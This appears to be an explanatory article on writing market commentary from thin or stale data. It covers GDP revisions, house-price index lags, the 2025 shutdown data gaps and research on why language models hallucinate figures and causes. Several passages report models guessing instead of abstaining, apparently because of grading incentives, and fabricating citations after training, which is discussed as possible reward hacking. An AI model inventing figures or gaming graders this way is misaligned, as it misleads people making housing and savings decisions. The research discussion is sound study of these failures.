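# How AI systems should write market commentary when the data are thin or stale

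## What market commentary is, and how its data become thin or stale

Market commentary is short writing about the state of a market or an economy, such as an estate agent's quarterly page on local house prices, a fund manager's letter to investors, or a news story on the morning a growth figure comes out. People read it before they buy a house, fix a mortgage or move their savings. Economists, brokers and journalists used to write all of it. Readers and firms now also ask language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to write it, and they often give the model just a few sales or a figure from last spring, or no data at all.

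### Figures, causes and forecasts

Most commentary mixes figures that show what happened, explanations of why it happened, and forecasts of what will come next. Wiseman (2026), in the Associated Press story *US economy expanded at solid 2.1% pace in January-March*, included all three. The story reported that US gross domestic product (GDP, the country's output of goods and services) grew at an annual rate of 2.1%. Wiseman hedged the causes, writing that the surge in business investment was "probably reflecting" a boom in artificial intelligence, and that weak consumer spending was a sign that households "may be cutting back" because of higher gasoline prices. The forecasts came from named people, including Michael Reid of RBC Capital Markets, who expected investment in data centres to lose momentum.

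A hedge is wording or a number that shows how uncertain a statement is. Wiseman had reason to hedge the causes but not the 2.1% figure, which anyone can check against the official release in a minute. Causes are harder to check. The national accounts split growth into components, so a writer can state as arithmetic that investment added to growth and imports subtracted from it. But the accounts don't show why shoppers held back. To blame gasoline, a writer needs other evidence, such as a household survey or a comparison between regions. Without it, the explanation is an unsupported cause. Nobody can check a forecast until later, so it matters whose forecast it is.

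### One growth figure in four versions

Even the figure was less certain than it looked. It came from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts. Its reference period, the time it describes, was January to March 2026. Its release date was June 25, almost three months after the quarter ended, and BEA had already published two other values for the same quarter. The table shows BEA's estimates for the quarter, from the first estimate through *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 1st Quarter 2026* (2026) and *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) to the release of September 30.

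| Released in 2026 | Estimate | Growth, Q1 2026 (annual rate) | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late April | Advance | 2.0% | (first figure) |
| May 28 | Second | 1.6% | Lower investment and consumer spending |
| June 25 | Third | 2.1% | Lower imports, partly offset by lower consumer spending |
| September 30 | Revised | 2.5% | Annual update of the accounts |

Each row is a vintage, meaning the series as it stood on a given day. Wiseman called the June number the "final estimate", but it was revised fourteen weeks later.

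BEA revises its estimates because it publishes them before the most complete source data, such as tax records, are available. Those data can take months or years to arrive, according to the agency's review of its own record (BEA, 2026), so it issues an advance estimate about 30 days after the quarter ends and improves it at about 60 and 90 days. BEA says its yearly updates typically add new and revised source data for at least the previous five years, so a growth figure from 2022 can change in 2026.

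A revision can also change the conclusions a commentator should draw even when GDP growth barely changes. Economists watch private final sales, the sum of consumer spending and private fixed investment, as a gauge of underlying demand. BEA put their growth at 2.5% in the advance estimate, 2.4% in the second and 1.7% in the third. In April a commentator could correctly have written that private demand was growing faster than GDP (2.5% against 2.0%). By the end of June the estimates showed the reverse (1.7% against 2.1%).

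A writer citing an early estimate of GDP growth should leave room for revision. BEA found that between 2000 and 2024 the average change from the advance to the third estimate, ignoring its direction, was 0.52 percentage points. The average revision to the latest available estimate is larger, at 1.2 points (BEA, 2023). BEA (2023) also found that early estimates correctly showed whether GDP was rising or falling 95% of the time, and whether growth was above, near or below trend about 78% of the time. A writer can therefore safely say "the economy grew" on the day of an advance estimate, but not "growth edged up from 1.9% to 2.0%", because that change is a fraction of the usual revision. Early estimates for individual states change even more, by an average of 1.92 points.

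The average revision understates how much the figures for some quarters change. BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put growth at 3.4% on October 29. Four weeks later, BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised it to 4.3%, a revision nearly twice the usual size at that stage. After the revision, Brown (2026) wrote in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* that the economy had "even more momentum than previously understood". A summary from early November based on the 3.4% figure was accurate when written but stale by the end of the month.

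### Why property figures run late

House price data reach readers later than GDP data do. Houses sell rarely and no two are alike, so a simple average of sale prices changes with the mix of houses sold. A repeat-sales index avoids this problem by pairing two sales of the same house and measuring the change in price between them. The best-known American one is the Case-Shiller index. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *S&P Cotality Case-Shiller Home Price Indices Methodology* describes a three-month moving average, in which the index for each month draws on sales pairs from that month and the two before it.

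S&P Dow Jones Indices' *S&P Cotality Case-Shiller Index Reports Annual Gain in September 2026* (2026) came out on November 24 and showed national home prices up 2.1% on the year. But the "September" figure covers sales that closed in July, August and September (McBride, *Case-Shiller*, 2026). Some of the July closings followed contracts signed in May, so the figure partly reflected prices agreed six months before it was published.

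The averaging also blurs turning points. Suppose prices dropped 3% on September 1 and stayed there. With equal numbers of sales each month, the index would fall by about 1% in each of September, October and November, and the November reading would not appear until late January. For two or three releases, a commentator would describe a sudden drop as a gradual decline.

Other indexes give different figures for much the same period. Cotality, the data firm whose name the Case-Shiller index also carries, has its own index. On November 4, Randall (2026), in *Home price growth slows as inventory and mortgage rates weigh on market*, reported that Cotality's index for September was up 1.7% on the year and down 0.3% on the month. The Federal Housing Finance Agency's index rose 2.5% in the year to the third quarter, according to McBride. These figures can all be correct because the indexes cover different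 sales and combine them differently, so "house prices rose 2%" means little until the writer names the index and the period. It means even less for any one city, since the same Case-Shiller release showed prices up 6.9% in Chicago and down 1.9% in Seattle.

Commercial property data are slower still. Offices and warehouses sell so rarely that funds rely on appraisals, which are valuers' estimates of what a building would sell for. Valuers draw on past sales and their own previous valuation, so economists often model appraisals as a partial adjustment, in which the appraised value closes some fraction of the gap to the market price each quarter. If the fraction is 40% and market prices fall 10% at once, appraised values are down 4% after one quarter, 6.4% after two and 7.8% after three. A fund's report can therefore show values still falling long after market prices have stopped.

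A figure is stale when newer releases or events have overtaken it, or when it is too old for the question. A lag alone does not make it stale. In early December 2026, the September Case-Shiller reading was the newest available. It was recent enough for a question about the summer, but too old for one about what a house would sell for that week.

### A month that nobody measured

Sometimes there is no figure at all. From October 1 to November 12, 2025, a lapse in funding shut down much of the US federal government, including most of the price collection for the consumer price index (CPI), the main measure of inflation. According to its *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which compiles the index, could not collect survey prices for October, judged that collecting them afterwards would be costly and possibly inaccurate,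 and issued no October report.

BLS still needed earlier prices to compare with November's, so it carried old ones forward. For most goods and services it used September's prices, and the index caught up in November. Rents took longer because BLS surveys a different group of rented homes each month and returns to each group after six months. It takes the sixth root of the six-month change as the monthly rise. The homes due in October had last reported in April, so carrying their rents forward produced an October increase of exactly zero. When the same homes were surveyed again in April 2026, the formula took the sixth root of a twelve-month change. If rents were rising steadily at 3% a year, or about 0.25% a month, this method would show 0% for October 2025 and 0.49% for April 2026, and the measured level of rents would be slightly too low in the months between. Both figures would result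 from the method rather than a change in the rental market, so a commentator would be wrong to attribute April's jump to a shortage of flats.

Cameron (2026), in *Inflation report finds prices rose faster than expected before midterms*, reported that prices rose 0.4% in October 2026 but that the annual rate was missing, because BLS had no October 2025 index to compare with the new one. A writer who wants an annual rate for October could easily use September's 3.7% instead.

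The 2025 federal government shutdown affected jobs data differently. The monthly payroll count comes from employers' records, which firms can supply late. The unemployment rate comes from interviews with households about a particular week, and "the household survey cannot be conducted retrospectively," wrote Erika McEntarfer, a former head of BLS (quoted in Fortune, 2025). So there is no unemployment rate for October 2025. BLS's *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey* explains that there is also none for the fourth quarter, because a third of the data for it does not exist. November's rate was less reliable than usual. Only 64.0% of households responded, a record low, and the rate had to be compared with September's, two months earlier. It needed to move 0.26 percentage points for BLS to call the change statistically significant, up from 0.21.

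That winter, S&P Dow Jones Indices' *S&P Cotality Case-Shiller Index Reports Annual Gain in October 2025* (2025) handled the missing data well. In it, Nicholas Godec compared house prices with inflation of "around 3.1%" and explained that, because of the shutdown, this figure was based on a provisional index from the Treasury. Delays had also left S&P Dow Jones Indices without enough October sales records for Detroit, so it published no October value for the city.

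### Nine sales in a small town

Data are thin when they include too few observations, or come from too narrow a sample, to support the claim a writer bases on them. National statistics are rarely thin, but local property figures often are.

A town records 16 house sales last quarter and 9 this quarter. The average of the logarithm of price, a standard choice because it stops one mansion from dominating, implies a rise of 6%. Within a quarter, log prices have a standard deviation of 0.35, which is to say that a typical house sells for something like 30% below or 40% above the middle of the market. If the sales are independent draws from the same broad stock of houses, the standard error of the change is

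0.35 × √(1/9 + 1/16) ≈ 0.146.

In logs, a 6% rise is 0.058. The 95% interval runs 1.96 standard errors either way, from −0.228 to 0.344, which is about −20% to +41%, so the sales fit a slump and a boom about equally well. If true prices had not moved at all, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, up or down, about 69% of the time. For the 95% interval around a 6% rise to just exclude zero, the town would need roughly 280 sales in each quarter.

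A change in the mix of houses sold can raise the average price even if no house becomes more expensive. Suppose the town has only small houses at $200,000 and large ones at $400,000, and neither price changes. Last quarter 8 of the 16 sales were large. If 5 of this quarter's 9 are large, the geometric average rises 3.9%. If 6 are, it rises 12.2%, so one buyer choosing a large house instead of a small one adds about eight percentage points to the measured growth. The interval above allows for this kind of chance variation, but not for a systematic shift in the mix, such as large houses tending to sell in summer or a builder finishing an estate of them. Such a shift biases the average without showing up in the standard error. A repeat-sales index would remove much of the problem in a city, but here few of the nine houses are likely to have a recent earlier sale to pair with.

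### Where a language model gets its figures

A model asked for market commentary can draw on its training, documents it looks up, or a table the user pastes into the request.

A trained model retains many published figures up to its knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. For example, if a model's data end in July 2026, they may include 2.0%, 1.6% and 2.1% for first-quarter growth, the last in news stories that describe it as final. They cannot include 2.5%, which was published later. When the model recalls one of these figures, the release date does not come with it. Unless the prompt or a tool supplies today's date, the model also cannot work out how old its newest figure is.

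Retrieval, which means fetching documents or figures when someone asks a question, lets a model use data from after its training cutoff, but it can also return old pages that read as if they were current. A search for the latest Case-Shiller gain can return S&P Dow Jones Indices' *S&P Cotality Case-Shiller Index Records Annual Gain in June 2025* (2025), with a national rise of 1.9%, the October 2025 release, with 1.4%, or the September 2026 release, with 2.1%. Their titles differ by little more than the month. Even a single page can lead to two versions of the data. The text of the June GDP release still gives 2.1%, but according to a note at the bottom, the linked tables will always show the newest data. A model that took the headline figure from the text and the components from the tables would be mixing two versions of the same quarter.

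A table in the prompt can be out of date even though the user chose it. A column headed "Q3 2026 GDP growth" with 3.4 beneath it doesn't show that BEA has since published 4.3. An as-of date, the date up to which the data run, would help, but people often leave it off when they copy figures out of a spreadsheet. Explanations for missing values can also be lost. In its database and its data feed for programmers, BLS marks the missing October 2025 values with a dash, and its inflation calculator does not use that month. For the unemployment series, BLS adds a footnote giving the reason in most formats, but its CSV and text files, the plain formats that people most readily paste into a chatbot, show only the dash. If asked for average unemployment in the fourth quarter of 2025, a model working from such a file could average November and December and report a figure for a quarter in which BLS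 declined to publish one.

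## Why a language model fills gaps with confident figures and causes

When BLS had no October 2025 prices to publish, it put a dash in the table. A language model asked for the same figure may well invent a number and an explanation for it. Researchers call a plausible but false statement from a model a hallucination. They disagree about why models hallucinate, and most of their evidence comes from trivia, science and law rather than markets.

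### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model to a student who bluffs in an exam. Most tests that developers use to rank models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a user asks how much house prices rose in a small town last year, and the model's best guess, 3%, has a 5% chance of being right. Under this grading, guessing earns 0.05 points on average and declining to give a figure earns none. Any guess with some chance of being right scores higher on average than declining, so developers who keep the highest-scoring version of a model will tend to keep one that guesses.

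Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, another language model scores answers from 1 to 10, and they thought "I don't know" might still score lower under its rubric than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

Their remedy is to charge for mistakes and to tell the model the price. The instructions name a confidence threshold, t. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is c, its expected score from answering is

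c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when c is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a mistake costs 3 points. (The paper's text gives 2, which does not follow from its own formula.) A model that is 60% sure would expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should abstain. Under right-or-wrong grading the same answer is worth +0.6.

*Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's summary of the research, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two rows below apply the penalties for t = 0.5 and t = 0.75 to those results.

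| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Points per question, mistakes free | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Points per question, mistakes cost 1 | −0.04 | −0.51 |
| Points per question, mistakes cost 3 | −0.56 | −2.01 |

The older o4-mini attempted about twice as many questions but got only two more in every hundred right. It scores slightly higher on accuracy, but far lower when the scoring penalizes mistakes. The comparison doesn't prove that grading made o4-mini guess, since the two models differ in many other ways.

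The scheme needs adapting for market commentary because it assumes one question with one answer, whereas a paragraph on the housing market may contain ten figures. Kalai and colleagues suggest counting a longer response as an error if it contains any falsehood, though they add that degrees of error would be more natural. Under the strict rule, a paragraph with ten independent figures, each 95% likely to be right, has about a 60% chance of containing no errors. A model with a threshold of 0.75 would have to withhold the whole paragraph, even though each figure is well above the threshold. It makes more sense to score each figure separately. Even then, the scheme gives no credit for a useful hedge such as "up about 6%, but from only nine sales".

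### Facts that appear once

Grading may explain why a model guesses when it could abstain, but not why it lacks the right figure. Kalai and colleagues look for the cause of that in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. They prove that pretraining leads to errors even if every document is accurate.

Their proof starts from the observation that producing true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones. Apart from some correction terms, a model's rate of false statements is at least twice the rate at which it would misclassify statements as true or false. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's, so a model can't classify claims about birthdays that its training text never mentioned.

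The paper uses a method from Alan Turing to estimate how many such facts are missing. If many items in a sample appear exactly once, there are probably many more that did not appear at all, and the share of the sample made up of one-off items estimates the chance that the next item will be new. So if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The result assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often it is right, which pretraining encourages. It also needs a lot of data, because one of the corrections lowers the bound by (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. That is about 12 percentage points for a million examples and 1.5 for a hundred million.

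This seems likely to matter for small firms and local markets, although that is an inference the authors did not test. Thousands of pages carry the US growth rate for the first quarter of 2026, but the median house price in a small town that quarter may appear on only one estate agent's page, and a small private company's revenue in only one filing. Such facts probably have a high one-off share, so a model relying on memory should often get them wrong.

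House prices are more predictable than birthdays. If prices rose 2% across a region, a guess of 2% for one of its towns will often be close. This makes the model's errors smaller but harder to catch, because the figure looks reasonable even though nobody measured it.

The theory is also of little help with stale data. *Innovation* (2026), a paper on the version of the theory that Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2024, explains that a "fact" in that version is any statement in the pool of documents from which the training text comes. By that definition, BEA's superseded 2.1% growth figure is still a fact because news stories contain it, so a model that repeats it has not hallucinated.

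Retrieval can help with both missing and outdated figures. But Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when the search doesn't find a clear answer.

### Can a model tell when it doesn't know?

The remedy works only if something inside the model distinguishes figures it has learned from figures it is making up. In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue that nothing does, because a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, continues patterns of words and cannot detect when a pattern no longer matches the facts. They argue that rewards might teach it to write "I don't know" more often, but not when to write it. Ackermann and Emanuilov also tested an external checker, the Licensing Oracle, which compared each claim with a structured store of facts and blocked those that failed. They report that it prevented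 every false answer in their experiments.

That is a good argument for checking figures against a database, which a writer of market commentary can often do, but the model may still have a useful signal of its own. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers took the probabilities that OpenAI's GPT-4o assigned to its answers, adjusted them, and grouped the answers by confidence. The correlation between a group's confidence and its error rate was −0.97. Confidence was also the best predictor of when GPT-4o abstained. The model abstained about half the time when its confidence was 77%, although nobody had given it a threshold.

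This result counts against Ackermann and Emanuilov, but it also fits poorly with a simple version of the grading argument. A model shaped only by right-or-wrong tests should answer at any confidence above zero. GPT-4o instead behaved roughly as if a mistake lost it 3.3 points (0.77/0.23).

Stating a penalty in the prompt has worked less well. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models kept answering as the stated penalty for a mistake rose, and their average scores fell below zero, especially on hard tests. Adding a sentence that told the models to use their confidence to decide whether to abstain did not help either. One possible reading of both papers is that models have a default level of caution that a prompt barely changes. A user who writes "only give figures you are sure of" should therefore not rely on that sentence. Developers may do better by building the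 penalty into training, as in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026).

### Price moves that nobody can explain

Gaps in market commentary can involve causes as well as figures. People who write market reports attach a cause to almost every move, yet economists have struggled to find causes for most of the movement in share prices.

In *R²* (1988), Richard Roll tried to explain the returns of large stocks using general economic influences and the returns of other companies in the same industry. Even with hindsight, these accounted for only about 35% of the variation in monthly returns and 20% in daily returns. Roll then removed the days around news reports about each company. If company news had caused much of the unexplained movement, the remaining days should have been easier to explain, but the share of variation he could explain hardly rose.

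Roll suggested that traders might be acting on private information or caught up in occasional frenzies. Cornell (1990) tested this in *Volume And R2* by dropping the days with the heaviest trading. R² rose, as it should if Roll was right, but the results were not strong.

In *What Moves Stock Prices?*, Cutler, Poterba and Summers (1988) measured how much of the movement in the whole stock market economic news could explain. They predicted seven monthly series, including industrial production, inflation and interest rates, from past data and treated the prediction errors as news. This news explained about a fifth of the variation in monthly stock returns between 1926 and 1985. They also tried a looser method that included economic data from the following months, in case investors had anticipated them. Overall, they found it difficult to attribute more than a third of the variation to economic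 news.

The authors also tested whether wars, elections and other events that don't appear in monthly statistics explained the rest. They picked 49 major events between 1941 and 1987, all lead stories in the *New York Times* that its business pages had linked to the market. The market moved by an average of 1.46% on those days, up or down, compared with 0.56% over the whole period. The effect is real but modest, given that they had deliberately tilted the list towards big reactions, and few days bring news on that scale.

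Finally, they listed the 50 largest one-day moves since 1946 beside the explanations the *New York Times* gave. Some causes were obvious, such as President Eisenhower's heart attack in 1955, when the market fell 6.6%. On a few days the newspaper said it had no explanation. When prices fell 6.7% in September 1946, it found "no basic reason for the assault on prices". More often it printed a reason that seems too small for the move. It blamed worry about the dollar and the trade deficit for the crash of October 19, 1987, when the market lost a fifth of its value.

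Later researchers have disputed how much of this movement is unexplained. Boudoukh, Feldman and colleagues (2012), in *Which News Moves Stock Prices?*, used software to sort relevant company news from the rest by type and tone. With better sorting, R² differed between days with news and days without, contrary to Roll's finding. Frydman, Goldberg and Mangee (2015), in *New Evidence for the Present-Value Model of Stock Prices*, go further and conclude that news about fundamentals largely drives stock prices. So some of the gap that Roll found reflected crude measures of news. But these findings don't help a commentator who has only a price table, and so no measure of news.

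### What newspapers get right

Newspaper explanations of market moves have some value, and the best evidence for this comes from Baker, Bloom and colleagues (2022), in *What Triggers Stock Market Jumps?*. For that study, trained readers reviewed next-day newspaper coverage of 8,022 large daily moves in 19 national markets. For the United States, "large" meant at least 2.5% in either direction. The readers sorted each explanation into one of 17 categories, including "unknown", and recorded how confident the journalist sounded.

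Newspapers gave no identifiable reason for 17% of American market jumps since 1900. Over the past 90 years, the unexplained share fell from about 35% to 10% in both the United States and Britain. Journalists may have got better at finding causes, or only more willing to name one. Baker and colleagues favour the first explanation and credit better economic statistics and more specialised reporters. Their clarity index combines the journalist's confidence, the share of readers who found a cause, how easily the article could be sorted, and how much readers agreed. On days with high scores, more of the market's movement tended to come in a single 15-minute burst, as one would expect if news had caused it. Jumps that newspapers attributed to central banks or elections also clustered after central bank announcements and elections, although the readers were not checking the dates of those events.

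However, for jumps since 1980, two readers chose the same detailed category only 59% of the time, compared with about 13% if they had sorted at random. When US stocks rose 5% on December 26, 2018, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that investors were at a loss to explain it, the *New York Times* pointed to strong holiday shopping, and the *Los Angeles Times* offered three explanations, including a planned US delegation to China. Someone who read only the *New York Times* or only the *Los Angeles Times* would have seen an explanation but no sign that other reporters disagreed.

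These jumps occur on only 3.5% of American trading days. Most commentary covers the other days, when shares move by a fraction of a percent and the case for naming a cause is presumably weaker. It can be weaker still for local property. In the small town with nine sales, a writer who credits the 6% rise to a new railway station may be explaining only noise.

### How a model could learn the habit

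None of these studies shows that a language model trained on market reports learns to attach causes as their writers do, but we can infer it from how models are trained. Pretraining trains a model to predict what comes next in a document. If 95 out of 100 market reports follow "shares fell 1%" with a reason, a well-fitted model will usually continue with a reason too. The reporter had at least looked at that day's news, whereas a model given only a column of prices is likely to add a cause without having seen any. Researchers testing generated financial reports have seen models add causes from outside the supplied data, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

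There is better evidence for a related mechanism, in which a familiar association overrides facts that the model already has. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, plus one fact that ruled out one of them. Across eight model configurations, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% in the version that gave only the names as choices. Many errors remained even when the model correctly answered a separate question about the facts it needed. The team also posed everyday problems, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models chose to walk, since walking is usually associated with short distances, even though the car had to be there to be washed.

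The same error could occur in housing commentary. Articles about falling house prices very often mention rising mortgage rates, so a model given a table in which prices and mortgage rates both fell might still blame higher rates. Hu and colleagues did not test financial writing, so this is a prediction from their work. Still, it suggests that supplying the right data may not be enough, and that someone should check each stated cause against the table.

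### Does preference training reward confidence?

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further on judgments of its answers. People or other models compare pairs of answers, a "reward model" learns to predict which they will prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that score well. If the judges like confident prose and rarely check the figures, this process could teach the model to sound sure. The 2025 review *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* makes this argument and adds that language models acting as judges favour longer answers and can mark fluent falsehoods as correct.

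The review restates the argument without testing it. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), another summary of the research, cites evidence that human raters prefer answers that agree with them. This preference is a related weakness, but it might also lead a rater who believes the market is uncertain to prefer a hedged answer.

Something in later training seems to worsen calibration. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model's confidence matched its accuracy more closely before reinforcement learning than after it. The comparison doesn't separate any effect of judges preferring confident prose from the effects of everything else that changed.

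Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested this more directly by measuring how often models invent references. A fake reference, like a made-up market figure, looks as good as a real one until somebody checks. Naboulsi put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to the same models before and after further training. Fabrication rose from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations raised it sharply in the later versions, but not in the base models. Naboulsi also built a simple preference model that was given only surface features of the citations, with no information about whether the works existed. It scored the later versions' output higher 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations.

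One would expect all of this if training rewards the appearance of evidence, but Naboulsi's own verdict is "possibly, but not proven". Before collecting any data, Naboulsi had also predicted that fabrication would rise most where it was most tempting, and that prediction failed. The later versions may simply be better at following instructions, so they produce references when a user asks for them. The 86% figure describes a preference model that Naboulsi designed, not one that a company used in training.

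Kalai and colleagues, however, cite studies in which training on human or AI preferences reduced some hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. These results are compatible with Naboulsi's. A judge can easily recognise a famous myth and mark it down, but may not bother to look up the median price in a small town. If so, preference training would reduce fabrication on well-known subjects but not on obscure ones. Naboulsi notes that to settle the matter, researchers would have to change the reward during training and see whether fabrication changes.

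## Tests that ask models for economic figures

Official statistics are convenient for testing whether a model guesses, because an agency has published the right answer. Economists and statisticians have asked models for growth, inflation and unemployment figures and compared the replies with the official numbers. Some gave the model no web access, to see what it had retained from training. Others used ordinary chatbots that could search the web or read a document. These chatbots could look up newer figures, so gaps in memory do not explain all their mistakes.

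All the models in these tests are now old. The main memory tests used models released in 2023 and 2024, and the latest chatbot test appeared in March 2026. Newer models may well score higher, so the results are better evidence of how such errors arise than of how often a current model makes them.

### What a model remembers

In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for US figures from January 1990 to February 2025. The version they used had a knowledge cutoff of October 2023. They named a series and a date, and asked for a precise answer with a confidence score from 0 to 100. The table shows the average size of the model's errors, in percentage points.

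| | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth (first estimate) | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| Inflation | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Ten-year Treasury yield | 0.06 | 0.48 |

For periods before its knowledge cutoff, GPT-4o's figures were almost as accurate as looking them up. For later periods, its errors were six to ten times as large, although the GDP comparison covers only six quarters. Its inflation figures were off by an average of 0.38 percentage points, and it got the direction of the monthly change right only 56% of the time.

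GPT-4o never declined to give any of these four figures for dates after its cutoff, though it did decline to give the S&P 500 share index on 62 of 354 trading days. Its confidence scores were no help either. For inflation after the cutoff, the correlation between confidence and the size of the error was +0.70, so figures with higher confidence scores tended to have larger errors. Seventeen months are too few to establish a pattern, but a writer should not base hedges on scores like these. The model wrote these scores as part of its answer, whereas the measures that tracked GPT-4o's errors in the abstention experiment were adjusted internal probabilities.

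GPT-4o's S&P 500 figures for dates after its training cutoff were wrong by 16.9% on average, and nearly all of them were too low. Share prices had risen a long way since October 2023, so the model was probably still giving levels from around the end of its training. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues supplied the closing levels of the previous two days, the average error fell to 0.64%. Even then, GPT-4o got the direction of the day's move right only 54% of the time, so the fresh data didn't give it any real ability to predict the market.

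Some series are harder for models to recall than others. In *Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for quarterly figures going back to the 1940s. For the 2010s, its root mean square error was 0.07 points for unemployment and 0.15 for inflation, but 1.07 for GDP growth and 2.6 for growth in industrial production. Unemployment and annual inflation change slowly, so a rough memory of the period gets close to the right figure. Growth rates vary more from quarter to quarter, and Claude's answers followed recessions and recoveries but missed many of the swings in between.

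Claude's errors were larger for earlier decades. Its typical error for GDP growth in the 1950s was 3.68 points. This may be because less text about those years is available online, but the economy was also more volatile then, which would increase the errors of any model that smooths its figures.

Claude also did worse on very recent figures, with its errors roughly doubling for most series over the year before its April 2024 cutoff. News stories mention a figure at once, but books and academic papers take months or years to appear, so the training data contain fewer mentions of the latest quarters, which are the ones market commentary usually covers.

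Crane and colleagues told Claude to always give a single number because their first prompts produced many ranges and many failures to answer. Their study therefore did not measure how Claude would have hedged without that instruction. The instruction makes sense in a study of recall, but a firm that put it in its commentary software would remove hedges its readers need. Under this instruction, Claude supplied figures up to early 2027, almost three years past its cutoff. Claude treated these figures as forecasts in its reasoning, but a program that extracted only the number would lose that label.

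### Figures that no agency published

Crane and colleagues also asked Claude for the first estimate and the fully revised figure for GDP growth in each quarter. For the 2010s, its typical error was 0.55 points for first estimates and 1.07 for fully revised figures. Newspapers cover first estimates much more heavily than revisions, which may be why Claude recalled the first estimates better.

Claude's answers also blended first estimates with revised figures. Using data from 1980 to 2019, Crane and colleagues calculated which mix of the two best matched the answers. When they asked for the revised figure, the best match was 59% revised figure and 41% first estimate. When they asked for the first estimate, it was 66% first estimate and 34% revised figure.

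Take the first quarter of 2026, for which BEA first published growth of 2.0% and now publishes 2.5%. A model that had seen both and mixed them in these proportions would answer

0.59 × 2.5 + 0.41 × 2.0 ≈ 2.3%

if asked for the revised figure, and about 2.2% if asked for the first estimate. BEA has never published either number for that quarter, so a reader who tried to check one would find no release that contained it. The proportions are averages, and Claude's individual answers typically differed from the mixture by about 1.4 points.

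Models may also mix up information from neighbouring quarters. Crane and colleagues told Claude to ignore everything after the quarter in question, then checked whether its errors were related to the next quarter's surprise, meaning the difference between actual growth and what professional forecasters had expected. If Claude had followed the instruction, the next quarter's surprise could not have affected its answer.

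In a simple comparison, Crane and colleagues found no relationship between Claude's growth figure for one quarter and the surprise in the next, meaning the gap between actual growth and the forecast. After they controlled for current growth, past growth and the forecast itself, each percentage point of surprise moved Claude's figure for the earlier quarter by about 0.16 points in the data since 1990. If the economy grew 2% this quarter and forecasters expected 2% again next quarter, but growth came in at 5%, Claude's figure for this quarter would be about half a point higher than if the forecasters had been right. Crane and colleagues call this preliminary evidence, and the relationship disappears when they pool all the years from 1960 to 2024, including the pandemic. If the effect is real, it would blur sudden changes in growth, much as the three-month average does in the Case-Shiller index.

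### Which release is the latest?

A commentator also has to know which figures are already out. Crane and colleagues told Claude to assume it was 5 p.m. on a particular day and to name the latest month for which an agency had published a given series. They did this for 13 monthly series and every day of a 60-week period starting in January 2014, asking each question ten times. They counted a day as a failure for a series if more than half of the answers named a month whose figures had not yet been published.

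Claude failed most often on consumer prices, on just under 7% of days, but it failed on at least one of the 13 series on 20.2% of days. Small error rates add up when the errors fall on different days. If each series failed independently on 1.7% of days, about one day in five would include a failure.

Claude seems to have learned the usual release schedule but not the exact dates. BLS normally publishes its jobs report on the first Friday of the month. In January 2015 it published the report on the 9th, but Claude answered as if it had come out on the 2nd. A model that works this way would also make errors about the 2025 shutdown, because it would answer as if October's inflation figures had been published in November as usual.

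Claude more often made the opposite mistake, naming an older month when a newer figure was already out, especially for construction spending, producer prices and housing sales. In some answers, it said it was being conservative, so Crane and colleagues told it to name the newer release whenever it was at least 51% sure. Accuracy improved for construction spending but fell for consumer prices, because Claude now named many more releases that were not out yet. The new prompt mostly replaced one error with the other, but software that writes commentary can avoid both by looking up the agency's release calendar.

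### Forecasts of a past the model has seen

Memory also spoils many tests of forecasting. Testing a model's inflation forecasts against future data would take months or years, so researchers often simulate the past. They tell the model that it is May 2021, forbid it to use later information, and ask for inflation in May 2022.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that a test of a model's forecasts cannot measure skill if the outcome was in the training data. A correct forecast might come from good analysis or from memory, and nothing in the answer shows which. A wrong forecast is no more informative, because the model may be imitating a forecaster of the time. GPT-4o largely failed to follow their instruction to ignore everything after 2010. Asked whether growth in each quarter would exceed 2.5%, it was right for 97.6% of quarters before that date and 98.0% of quarters after it. For the few quarters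 after its real training cutoff, it was right 40% of the time.

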